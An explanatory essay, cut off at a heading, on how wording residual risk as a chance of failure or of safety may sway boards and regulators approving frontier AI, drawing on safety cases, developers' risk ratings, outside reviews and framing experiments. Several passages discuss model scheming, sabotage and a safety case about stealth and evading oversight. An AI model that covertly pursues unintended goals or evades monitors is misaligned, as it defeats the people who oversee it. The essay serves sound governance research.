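# How the wording of residual risk affects safety decisions by boards and regulators

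## What is residual risk, and what is a framing effect?

Residual risk is the risk that remains once all the safeguards on a system are in place. Every power station, aircraft and medicine carries some, so somebody has to decide whether it is small enough to accept. For an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system, this may be the developer's board, a senior executive or a government regulator. They seldom test the system themselves. Instead, they read a document in which others have described how much risk is left.

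The writer of that sentence can state either the chance of failure or the chance of no failure. Psychologists have shown since the early 1980s that people often judge the same facts differently depending on which version they read, and they call this a framing effect. It is much less clear how the wording affects directors or regulators judging an AI system. Experiments on them appear to be scarce, and most of the evidence comes from students, patients, doctors, consumers and public officials. Whether developers should have to state a risk both ways depends a good deal on how far that evidence applies to directors and regulators.

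### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step, with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use. The method formally entered Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown that a product was safe by following fixed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave developers little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. A safety case requires the developer to explain why the system is safe enough and to defend that explanation.

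*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending the practice to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The developer would write the safety case, usually before a major decision such as whether to deploy, so the party seeking approval would also draft the sentence that states the risk. A reviewer inside or outside the company would then examine the safety case before it went to the decision-makers, such as the board of directors or a regulator. A regulator could be both reviewer and decision-maker.

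A safety case has four parts in this scheme: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running. The objectives are what must be true for the system to count as safe enough. The arguments connect the evidence, such as test results and reports from outside experts, to those objectives, and the reader is supposed to treat the system as unsafe until the arguments are convincing. Buhl and colleagues give one numerical objective, only as an illustration, in which the risk is unacceptable if the model has a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

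They also note in a footnote that they use "safe enough" and "does not pose unacceptable risk" interchangeably. This is reasonable as a definition, but the first phrase emphasizes safety and the second emphasizes risk. Writers face this choice of wording even before anyone has estimated a probability.

Some critics say that safety cases give a false sense of assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well they work, although most practitioners think they are effective. Feakins and colleagues accept the method but object to how AI researchers have borrowed it. In older industries, a safety case accompanies a system from early development until its retirement, whereas much of the AI work concentrates on the moment of deployment. This criticism also applies to residual risk, because a figure that was correct at launch may not stay correct.

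### What accepting a residual risk means

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft standards, defines residual risk as the risk that remains after risk reduction measures. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. A figure such as "0.1%" is therefore an incomplete statement of risk unless it also specifies the kind of event.

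The guide describes a loop in which the developer identifies the likely users, the foreseeable misuse and the hazards, estimates the risk from each hazard, and reduces it until it is tolerable. Some risk always remains after this process. "Tolerable" means the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, so testing can help show whether a system meets that level but cannot determine what the level is.

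In a later vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), residual risk can contain risks that nobody has identified. An estimate of 0.1% may therefore cover only the failures somebody thought to look for. The vocabulary defines accepting a risk as an "informed decision to take a particular risk", after which the organisation has to keep monitoring and reviewing it. A board that accepts a 0.1% chance of serious failure has decided to go ahead knowing that the failure might happen. It could instead have asked for more safeguards or a narrower release, or refused altogether.

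The people who accept the risk are often not the people who would suffer the harm. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI risk framework and now under revision, leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will bear, but notes that residual risk falls directly on end users and affected communities. One reason it gives for documenting residual risk is that doing so requires the provider to consider the risks of deployment fully. If acceptance has to be informed, it depends heavily on how the decision-maker interprets the wording of that documentation.

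### One figure, two sentences

Suppose a developer estimates a 0.1% chance that its new model will cause a serious failure in the first year of deployment. It can report this to the board as "a 0.1% chance of serious failure", which is a negative frame because it describes the bad outcome, or as "99.9% safe", which is a positive frame.

In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie give the usual test of whether two statements mean the same thing. The statements are logically equivalent if the truth of each guarantees the truth of the other. In their medical example, a treatment has a 20% mortality rate within five years if and only if it has an 80% survival rate within five years, because every patient is either alive or dead at the five-year mark.

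"Safe" and "serious failure" are not exact opposites. Let F be the event that the model causes at least one serious failure in its first year. The developer estimates that P(F) = 0.001, so P(not F) = 0.999. The phrase "99.9% safe" matches the second number only if "safe" means exactly "no serious failure in the first year".

Suppose a director takes "safe" to mean no harm of any kind, and the model also has a 2% chance of a year with some lesser harm but no serious failure. The probability of a year that is safe in the director's sense is 0.999 − 0.02 = 0.979. The director who reads "99.9% safe" therefore forms a false belief, even though the developer's estimate was sound.

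ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. By this definition, a model with a 0.1% chance of serious failure is either safe or not, depending on whether that risk is tolerable. "99.9% safe" would then have to mean something else, perhaps that the developer is 99.9% confident that the model meets the definition, which is different from saying it has a 0.1% chance of serious failure. ISO/IEC also warn that the public often understands "safe" as protected from all hazards. They advise drafters to avoid using the word as a description where it adds no information, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

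The strict counterpart of "a 0.1% chance of serious failure in the first year" is therefore "a 99.9% chance of no serious failure in the first year". "99.9% safe" can replace this clumsier phrase as long as the reader knows what it is short for. Otherwise, the reader has received a different message, not the same message in a different frame.

### Framing effects and description invariance

A framing effect, in the strict sense, is a change in judgment or choice caused by describing the same facts in a different but equivalent way. A board shows a framing effect if it approves the model after reading the positive frame but would have refused it after reading the negative one, with everything else in the file the same.

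Such a change violates description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), count it among four principles that underlie expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. They rank the four by how hard they are to reject:

- Cancellation tells a chooser to ignore any circumstance in which the options have the same outcome. Many theorists reject it.
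- Transitivity requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. It is open to question.
- Dominance requires choosing an option that is better in one circumstance and at least as good in all the others. It seems essential.
- Invariance seems essential too, and is so basic that theorists usually assume it without listing it as an axiom.

If a year of deployment without a serious failure is worth 1 to the board, a year with one is worth −L, and refusing to deploy is worth 0, then expected utility can be used to compare the options. It weights each outcome by its probability, so deploying is the better choice if 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × L is greater than 0. This holds when L is below 999, meaning that a serious failure is less than 999 times as bad as a year without one is good. The formula depends only on probabilities and outcomes, which are the same in both sentences, so a director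 whose limit on L changes with the wording must be following some other rule.

Kahneman and Tversky (1984) state the principle in *Choices, Values, and Frames*: if people recognise two versions of a problem as equivalent when they see them together, they should choose the same way when they see only one. Directors can apply this without formal logic if they compare the two sentences and agree that they say the same thing. Sher and McKenzie think the principle is too strong as it stands, because a speaker's choice of words can itself give the listener information. They would require identical choices only where the two wordings also carry the same information.

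### Equivalent wording and selective emphasis

People also use "framing" more loosely, to mean the choice of which facts to present. Suppose one board reads in a summary of the safety case that outside testers failed to get past the model's safeguards, while another board reads in a different summary that the testers had only five days. Both statements may be true, but neither implies the other, so the boards have different information and could reasonably reach different decisions. This selective emphasis may mislead badly, but it does not violate description invariance, because the two descriptions are not equivalent.

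The difference between rewording a figure and adding a fact is easy to miss in a finished document. "A 0.1% chance of serious failure, down from 0.5% before safeguards" adds a favorable fact to the residual risk figure. A workable check is whether a reader could get from one statement to the other by arithmetic alone. A reader can get from 0.1% to 99.9%, once "safe" has its strict meaning, but can't work out the 0.5%. A rule that made the developer print both frames of the residual risk would address the choice of wording but not the choice of which facts to include, so the developer could still leave out the five days of testing.

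### Three types of framing

Experimenters have tested equivalent wordings in several ways, and for some years their results seemed to conflict. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) argued that researchers had been using the name "framing" for different procedures that drew on different mental processes, and it separated three types.

In attribute framing, the experimenter describes one feature of a thing positively or negatively and asks people to judge the thing. In *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, Levin and Gaeth had consumers rate ground beef described as either "75% lean" or "25% fat".

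In risky-choice framing, people choose between a sure thing and a gamble, and the experimenter describes both options as gains or both as losses. In the best-known problem, which Kahneman and Tversky reproduce, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. In the gain version, one programme will save 200 people, while the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the loss version, 400 people will die under the first programme, while the second has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. Each programme saves 200 people on average in both versions.

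Even here, the descriptions are equivalent only if the reader takes "200 people will be saved" to mean that the other 400 will die, which the sentence doesn't state. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, attributes part of the effect to such omissions. As with "safe", a reader may not find two sentences quite equivalent even when the writer does.

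Goal framing concerns messages that urge people to do something. Sher and McKenzie's encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* gives the example of a seatbelt campaign, which can describe the advantages of wearing a seatbelt or the disadvantages of not wearing one. The experimenter measures how well the message persuades people.

Describing a system as "99.9% safe" or as having "a 0.1% chance of serious failure" is attribute framing, since the board is judging one feature of one system. But boards usually have more to decide. If the alternative to deploying is a three-month delay at a known cost, the directors are weighing a sure loss against a gamble, and their choice resembles the disease problem, though with a far smaller probability. A memo that urges them to pay for another round of testing, by listing either what testing would prevent or what could go wrong without it, is like the seatbelt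 example. All three kinds of framing can occur in one meeting, and according to Levin and colleagues, a finding about one cannot simply be applied to the others.

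## How do AI developers state residual risk today?

AI developers state residual risk mostly in words. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) as "low" in its latest full assessment, published in August 2026. A board director who wants to express "low" as a probability, such as 0.1%, has to decide what number the word stands for.

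### The words developers use

Anthropic's risk ratings have risen since 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a practice report written before the company's policy required one, found "very low, but not fully negligible, risk" that models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the overall risk "Very low but not negligible". For the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, the rating was "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

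Anthropic thus used "very low" for models it thought differed in risk. Readers learn that the risk went up but not by how much. The wording would fit a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 as well as a rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Small changes in such ratings are also easy to miss. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the rating for automated research and development (R&D) as staying at "low". But METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, had recorded Anthropic's February conclusion on the same threat as "very low".

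All these conclusions name the bad outcome, so they are negative frames, though the adjective makes the outcome sound remote. The supporting argument is less consistent. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), one heading uses a negative frame, "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", while another names the good outcome, "Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated". If mitigation is only somewhat likely, there is a real chance that it fails, and stating the second claim that way would be much less reassuring.

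The two claims have to be combined, because the harm occurs only if such misalignment exists and the safeguards do not stop it. Suppose a director takes "very unlikely" to mean 2% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%, and assumes that a misaligned model would attempt a catastrophe. The chance that an attempt gets through is 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008, or 0.8%. A colleague who reads the same words as 0.1% and 80% gets 0.001 × 0.20 = 0.0002, or 0.02%, which is forty times smaller. These numbers are invented, but both readings are consistent with the headings.

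OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards on a highly capable model to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm (April 2025 version). OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not say what probability of such harm would be small enough. Axios reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. "Cannot rule out" is also a verbal statement, and it describes what the model may be able to do, without an estimate of how likely harm is.

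In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addresses scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) summarizes the top claim as being that the model "lacks the ability to cause severe harm" in this way. This categorical claim includes no statement of residual risk, even though the evidence for it consists of tests that could be wrong.

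The table sets these statements side by side. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out Anthropic's safety policy.

| Document | Words for the remaining risk | Probability in the statement | Frame | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, pilot report, 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible, risk" | None | Negative | Practice run, before any obligation |
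| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" | None | Negative | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" | None | Negative | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, August 2026, misalignment | "low" overall; "somewhat likely to be mitigated" in one supporting claim | None | Negative overall, positive in the supporting claim | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
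| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | None | Negative | OpenAI's leadership |
| Google DeepMind, scheming safety case, 2025 | The model "lacks the ability to cause severe harm" | None | Categorical denial of the harm | Unclear whether the case informed the deployment decision |

Developers do use numbers to describe capability. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, one threshold for automated R&D is a doubling in the rate of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years otherwise would. Another is whether models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. For the risk itself, the policy's stated aim is to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low".

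### What METR made of "low"

The misalignment threat in Anthropic's policy is that an AI system's sabotage will substantially and irreversibly raise the probability of a later global catastrophe. The risk described as "low" is therefore the chance that another probability will rise. To state this risk as a percentage, Anthropic would have to decide how large a rise counts as substantial.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this rating for METR. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July 2026 was indeed low, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's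 methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The developer and the reviewer used the same word, so a director who saw only the rating would conclude that they agreed. But they disagreed about what was keeping the risk low. That matters for the next decision because a risk that is low thanks to good safeguards may stay low when a stronger model arrives, while one that is low only because the model's capabilities are weak could rise.

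Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

METR's two reviews of the automated R&D rating show a similar split. In May 2026, METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models was "very low" but judged that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The reviewers would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone. They agreed because of information from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

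Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". If the wording of a survey shifts the answers, it also shifts the risk estimate, and stating the resulting estimate in both a positive and a negative frame would not correct for that.

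In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the August rating, this time with extensive access to non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A one-word rating can convey only one of these findings, and a board would presumably want to know both.

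A rating also depends on whether the safeguards worked as described. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter for dangerous requests, and then revised one of its past ratings for chemical and biological weapons for the worse. The earlier statement described the risk left after safeguards, but nobody had noticed the gap, so better wording could not have helped the people who relied on it.

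### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind argued that, to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether testers are watching. It also argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If both claims are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

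Six reviewers from Arcadia Impact, City St George's in London and the nonprofit SaferAI each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing this argument, which Google DeepMind published. They praised its clarity and the decision to publish it, but they doubted its first step, which assumes that ordinary oversight stops humans from causing severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, without any stealth.

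The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike examples are weaker than they look because nobody was scheming in either case, and a deliberate saboteur might still need stealth to get past colleagues who were looking for sabotage. The Knight Capital loss also falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which starts at losses of $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike failure meets that definition, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. That is enough to make the premise doubtful, but not to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

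The reviewers had to supply that definition because Google DeepMind had not given one in the safety case. The company had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers thought a developer must still specify the scale of harm it means until society reaches a consensus. They were also unsure whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The possible damage is very different in the two cases.

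The most important finding about residual risk in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* is that the safety case left some defeaters unresolved. Defeaters are reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. Google DeepMind had not quantified the risk they left or given a reason for accepting it, and had not published the kind of document in which engineers in other industries would quantify such risks. A decision-maker would therefore have had a confident main claim and a set of unresolved doubts, but no statement of how much the doubts mattered.

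Perhaps no decision-maker relied on the case. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it only as exploratory research. Their criticisms apply to the published argument, and internal documents may have been more complete.

### Who accepts the risk

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, rather than the board, usually decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The company's own specialists first assess the risks and draft the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps choose the board, receive the report only after that decision.

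In that report, Anthropic promises to analyze residual risk, which it calls the "leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations", and to explain whether the benefits justify it. External reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and have 30 days to comment. The two executives see any outside feedback that is available before they decide, but comments may arrive too late to affect the decision. A full external review is required only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the automated R&D threshold.

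The board and the trust need to approve the report themselves only when marginal risk plays a major part in the decision. Marginal risk is the danger a developer's models add to the danger from other companies' models. Suppose the chance of a certain kind of attack in a year is 3% without the new model and 3.1% with it. The developer could write that its model adds 0.1 percentage points, or that the world faces a 3.1% chance of attack. Both statements are true, but a reader who has only one cannot work out the other, so choosing between them is selective emphasis. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small.

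Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates decides whether to accept residual risk. So at both companies, the reader whose reaction to the wording matters most is an executive who is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

At other companies, outsiders may find it hard to tell who decides. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that most did not make clear who had the final say or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic, at 75%, described such a role in detail.

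In the same study, Stelling and colleagues looked for a stated risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. Every developer scored below 25%, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. A company that doesn't state a tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders can't easily see when that tolerance loosens. The scores cover written commitments, not conduct, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

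### What reaches regulators

Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk, as Stelling and colleagues explain. They must also submit a report on each covered model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. The code calls for estimates of the probability and severity of harm, but these can be in numbers, words or both, so a rating such as "low" can satisfy it.

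California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and apply them to both internal use and public release of their models. They must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes numerical thresholds for harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, but no minimum probability. The risk need only be "foreseeable and material". New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires developers to publish frameworks, and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

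None of these laws prescribes how a developer must word residual risk or requires both a positive and a negative frame. SB 53 may even encourage vagueness, because a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to keep the yearly chance of catastrophe below 0.1% would give a prosecutor a definite limit to test, unlike a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

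### Are percentages present or future practice?

Developers of the most capable AI systems currently publish their main conclusions about risk in words rather than numbers. Internal memos might contain percentages, but the public record gives little reason to assume that executives routinely choose between phrasings such as "99.9% safe" and "a 0.1% chance of serious failure", though this could become a choice they face in the future.

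Legal caution is probably not the only reason for this, since the numbers would be very hard to produce. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to set a confident upper limit on the risk even for the next few months. Axios reported that Anthropic had a related problem with an unreleased model it calls Model 2. The company's most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability, so it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports. A figure of 0.1% based on such evidence could look far more exact than it was.

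Cotra also criticizes the verbal claims, which are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so that readers can judge it for themselves. This would help a regulator with expert staff and time to study the material, but a board director with an hour before a vote would still depend on the summary sentence.

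Stelling and colleagues want risk tolerances stated as probabilities. Such a standard might resemble the illustrative objective of one in ten million per year in the 2024 proposal for frontier AI safety cases. If regulators adopted one, developers would have to report figures to compare with it, and they would routinely have to choose between writing "a 0.1% chance of harm" and "a 99.9% chance of no harm".

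For now, a rule requiring developers to state risk both as a chance of failure and as a chance of safety would have to apply to verbal descriptions. Subtraction converts "a 0.1% chance of serious failure" into a 99.9% chance of avoiding one, but "the risk is low" has no exact positive equivalent. A developer told to restate it positively might write "the model is very likely to be safe", and two directors could reasonably disagree about whether that was the same claim.

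## How much does the wording change acceptance, and in which direction?

People tend to accept something more readily when they read its chance of success than when they read its chance of failure. In experiments on a single product or treatment, the average difference is fairly small, though in one study of heart patients the positive frame nearly doubled acceptance. Separate research on choices between a sure thing and a gamble seems to point the other way, because describing the outcomes as losses makes people take more risk. A board deciding whether to deploy or delay a model faces both situations, so it is not obvious which way a negative frame would push its decision.

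Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students, patients, parents or consumers. They judged beef, operations and vaccines, and most were making hypothetical decisions.

### Ratings of a single thing

In Levin and Gaeth's beef experiment of 1988, consumers rated the "75% lean" meat as tastier than the "25% fat" meat.

Researchers usually report the size of such a difference as Cohen's d. This is the gap between the two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. Across 30 estimates from attribute-framing experiments published between 1997 and 2003, the weighted average was d = 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.34. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

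Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, recommends converting the effect size d into acceptance rates, which are easier to picture. If r = d / √(d² + 4), the rates for the two groups are 50% minus half of r and 50% plus half of r. For d = 0.26, r is about 0.13, so in a population that would otherwise split evenly, about 44% would accept under the negative frame and about 56% under the positive one.

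The individual results behind that average range from −0.60 to 2.03, and in 27% of them the negative frame produced the better ratings. The effect was smaller among students (0.22) than among other participants (0.45), which suggests that it is not limited to undergraduates, although only six estimates came from other participants. The two estimates from clinical problems averaged 0.90, but that is too few for a firm conclusion.

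All 30 estimates also came from experiments in which people made judgments but did not choose whether to accept or refuse anything, and a better opinion of a product does not always lead to a different decision. Kühberger describes a 2021 meta-analysis by Dolgopolova and colleagues of 25 studies on food, in which positive wording had a large effect on attitudes (d = 0.82) and almost none on intentions (d = 0.05). If directors behaved like these consumers, calling a model "99.9% safe" would make them feel better about it but would hardly change their votes.

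Kühberger cites work by Poor and Isaac (2023) in which the effect of attribute framing also shrank or disappeared once people had consumed the product and no longer relied on the description alone. Directors mostly have only a description of the risk to rely on.

Accepting a risk that falls on other people is partly a moral judgment, and the average effect for such judgments is larger. McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants on positive and negative wordings of moral problems, and found d = 0.50 when different people read the two versions. The analysis also found signs of publication bias (experiments that found no effect were less likely to be published), so 0.50 is probably too high. Many experiments on moral framing also ask people to choose between courses of action, as the disease problem does, whereas "99.9% safe" only describes one system.

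### "99% safe" and "one in 100"

The experiment closest to the wording of a residual risk concerned angioplasty, a procedure that widens a narrowed heart artery. Gurm and Litaker (2000) randomly assigned patients considering the procedure to watch one of two short videos. According to *How to communicate risk* (Court, 2016), one video said that 99% of patients "do not have any major complications", and the other said that one in 100 people suffer a complication. After the first video, 52% of patients said they would definitely or probably have the procedure, compared with 27% after the second. This difference is equivalent to a d of about 0.5, roughly twice the average for attribute framing.

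The two scripts, as Court gives them, are not strictly equivalent, because the first covers only major complications and the second covers complications of any kind. The second put more patients off, even though it is better news if read literally, since a 1% chance of any complication means at most a 1% chance of a major one. The scripts also differ in format, as one uses a percentage and the other a count of people. A count may bring a particular victim to mind, and Court suggests that patients who heard it thought "that could be me". Some of the 25-point gap may therefore be due to the count rather than the frame. A director reading about a model is less likely to picture being the one in 100, because the harm would mostly fall on others.

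Wording can even change how likely readers think a harm is. Jasper, Goel and colleagues (2001), in *Effects of framing on teratogenic risk perception in pregnant women*, studied how women judged the risk to a fetus from a drug that is safe in pregnancy. Half the women read that the chance of having a malformed child was 1–3%, and the other half that the chance of having a normal child was 97–99%. The first group put the risk at 14.9% on average and the second at 8.3%. The first group was also less willing to take the drug. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), so a repeat of the study could easily find a smaller one.

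More notably, both averages are several times the highest figure either group had read. A director who overestimated the developer's 0.1% in the same way would be deciding whether to accept a much larger risk than the one in the safety case.

There is more evidence on surgery. In a pooled analysis of the relevant experiments published by 2003, people preferred surgery about one and a half times as often when they read survival rates as when they read death rates (relative risk 1.51, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 1.64). That would be the ratio if, for example, 60% chose surgery after reading survival rates and 40% after reading death rates. Across studies of treatments, vaccinations and health habits, the effect of framing was still present but less convincing in the better-designed studies and in those that examined actual decisions, which are the kind boards make.

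Studies of COVID-19 vaccines have found mixed results. *The Effectiveness of Interventions for Increasing COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake* (2022) reviews an online experiment in which "95% safe" led more people to accept the less effective vaccines than "5% unsafe" did. This is nearly the wording of the board's example. In another trial in the same review, a news article about how well vaccines protect people had the same effect on intentions whether it was worded positively or negatively.

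Tan, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Effects of COVID-19 vaccine safety framing on parental reactions*, told 3,861 parents in mainland China either the rate of side effects or the rate of no side effects. Parents who read the rate of no side effects were more likely to think the government should prioritize vaccine safety, but only certain subgroups saw less risk or felt more trust.

Familiarity may explain some of this variation. *Positive Attribute Framing Increases COVID-19 Booster Vaccine Intention for Unfamiliar Vaccines* (2022) compared wordings such as "60% will not get a sore arm" and "40% will get a sore arm" for three real boosters among 1,222 UK participants. The positive frame raised people's intention to take the Moderna booster, the one they knew least about. People who already have an opinion of a vaccine presumably rely less on a new sentence about it. If so, wording should matter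 more when a board considers its first model of a new kind than a minor update, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Most of these studies measured what people said they would do. *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?* (2019), a review of how expectations produce side effects, describes one exception. Patients with heart or lung disease who were getting a real influenza vaccination read about its side effects in either a positive or a negative frame. Three days later, those who had read the positive frame reported fewer side effects and had missed less work. The wording therefore had effects outside the laboratory, but the study did not measure how many patients accepted the vaccination.

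### Does the effect survive at 0.1%?

Most of the probabilities in these experiments are far larger than 0.1%. Gurm and Litaker's 1% is ten times as large, and the 40% probability of a sore arm is 400 times as large.

At least one experiment tested a risk well below 0.1%. *How Should Doctors Frame the Risk of a Vaccine's Adverse Side Effects?* (Juanchich, Sirota and Holford, 2023) cites a study in which people read either that side effects occur in 1 of every 80,000 cases or that they do not occur in 79,999 of every 80,000. The positive frame again made people more willing to have the vaccine. One in 80,000 is 0.00125%, eighty times smaller than the developer's 0.1%, so framing can still affect people when the probability is tiny. But "79,999 of every 80,000" is an unusual phrase, and its large numbers may impress people in a way that "99.9%" would not.

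*Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* (2022) reports a much bigger trial on rare harms, in which 8,988 adults in the United States and the UK read about the chance of serious blood clots from a hypothetical vaccine, at a rate similar to that of existing vaccines. The researchers varied whether the number came with a verbal label or a comparison with another risk. They did not compare stating the chance of a clot with stating the chance of no clot. There is therefore very little direct evidence on positive and negative frames for risks near 0.1%, and it comes from people deciding about their own health.

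### When the risk is in words

Juanchich and colleagues' experiments are especially relevant to AI developers, who currently describe residual risk in phrases such as "very low". They asked people to imagine a family doctor offering them a COVID-19 vaccine and saying either that side effects were "unlikely" or that there was "a small probability" of them. They treat "unlikely" as the positive frame because it draws attention to the side effects not happening, and "a small probability" as the negative frame because it draws attention to them happening. Participants thought the two phrases conveyed similar probabilities.

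The doctor was also either warm and competent or cold and prone to mistakes. In the first experiment, with 191 participants, the positive frame increased people's willingness to be vaccinated if the doctor seemed trustworthy and reduced it if the doctor did not. Three larger experiments, with about 450 people each, mostly gave the same result for a trusted doctor. With a distrusted doctor, the frame either made no difference or had the reverse effect.

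The one exception came during public alarm about one of the COVID-19 vaccines, when unvaccinated participants responded better to a trusted doctor who used the negative frame. Juanchich and colleagues suggest that people who are already frightened may prefer someone who pays attention to the danger.

These findings suggest that naming a bad outcome does not always make a sentence negative. Anthropic's heading that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" draws attention to the chance that it will not happen, while "very low, but not fully negligible, risk" draws attention to the chance that it will. The two phrases might affect a board differently even if every director took them to mean the same probability. Their effect on a regulator may depend on whether it trusts the developer, and a reassuring phrase from a company with a poor record could make refusal more likely. However, participants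 in these experiments judged a doctor from a short description and a photograph, whereas regulators usually know far more about the companies they supervise.

### The disease problem

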